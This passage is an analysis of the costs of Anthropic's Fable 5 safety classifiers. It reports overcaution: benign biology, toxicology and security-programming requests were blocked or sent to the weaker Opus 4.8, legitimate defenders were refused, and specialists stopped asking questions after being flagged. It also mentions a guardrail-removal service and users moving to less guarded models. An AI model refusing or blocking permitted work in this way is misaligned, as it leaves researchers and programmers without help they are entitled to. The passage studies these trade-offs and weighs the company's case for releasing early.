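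No public evidence shows that Fable 5's classifiers caused a wave of wrongful suspensions. The 42,000 reversed bans show that wrongful bans happen in large numbers, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell how many began with a question about biology or code.

Campbell and colleagues measured how often models refused legitimate defenders, but nobody has documented a break-in that succeeded because a model had refused to find the vulnerability first. Such a case would be hard to prove, so the lack of one doesn't show that refusals do no harm. The fallback limits the harm in some cases. In the export-control dispute, Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, so a defender who was sent to Opus might have lost little.

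Some users move to other models when they are refused, as the developer of the chikungunya platform did with refused requests. Claburn quotes the founder of a service that removes models' guardrails, who predicts that people won't put up with refusals for long, but the founder has a commercial interest in saying so. Figures on how many honest users switched, and to what, would be better evidence than this example or the founder's prediction. When users move to a less guarded model, the first provider also stops seeing their work, which weakens its monitoring.

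### Questions people stop asking

Self-censorship doesn't appear in a provider's logs, since the user never sends the message. The best evidence of it comes from studies of government surveillance. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use*, found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the revelations about US surveillance in June 2013. Marthews and Tucker, in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, found that Google searches fell for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government. Reading an encyclopedia article about terrorism is legal and usually innocent, so many of those who stopped were probably students and curious readers.

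These results may not fully apply to chatbots, because a government can prosecute people, while an AI company mostly refuses to answer them. News coverage also changes what people look up, and its effect is hard to separate from that of fear. But a chatbot conversation reveals much more than a search term, and users have a concrete reason to worry if their provider reports others to the police.

In the one documented case of people withholding material from Fable 5, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation because Anthropic's 30-day data retention would have exposed its private questions. The foundation was concerned about confidentiality, not false flags, but the monitoring still prevented a legitimate use. Anthropic has since offered eligible business customers ways to use the model without this retention.

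Self-censorship can also make a detector look better than it is. Suppose 1,000 toxicologists use a service and a monitor flags 200 of them. If half of those 200 stop asking about toxicology, the number of false flags falls by 100 even though the monitor hasn't improved. A provider that tracks only flags and complaints would count this as progress. It could detect self-censorship by checking whether specialists' use of the service falls after their first flag, compared with that of similar specialists who weren't flagged.

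### The case for releasing early

Anthropic defends its broad blocking by saying that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed Fable 5 for everybody by weeks or months. Dianne Na Penn, its head of product management for research, told Goldman that the company knew it would block some benign requests at first, but wanted to make the model available safely as soon as it could.

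The timing makes this believable. The improved classifier arrived about two months after the launch, and Anthropic would have had less user feedback if it had held the model back. Programmers, analysts and writers could use a stronger model for most of that time, except during the weeks of export controls. After listing the absurd downgrades, Osmani still called Fable 5 the most capable model they had used for real work and planned to keep using it.

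How much a biologist lost depends on what Anthropic could have done instead. If it would have had to hold Fable 5 back until August, a biologist who was sent to Opus 4.8 in June got the model they would have been using anyway, and lost only some time and perhaps some money. If Anthropic could have built the August classifier without delaying the launch, the same biologist lost two months of better answers to ordinary questions. Anthropic says it couldn't have, which is plausible, but outsiders can't test the claim.

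The defence is weaker for programmers, who can't easily avoid the subject that triggers the classifier because fixing security bugs is part of ordinary programming. It also weakens the longer a block lasts. An eight-week broad block is a way to release a model early, but in September professional virologists and toxicologists were still being sent to a weaker model unless they had been admitted to an access programme. Relief for them depends on how quickly that programme grows, and Anthropic had then enrolled only its first participants.
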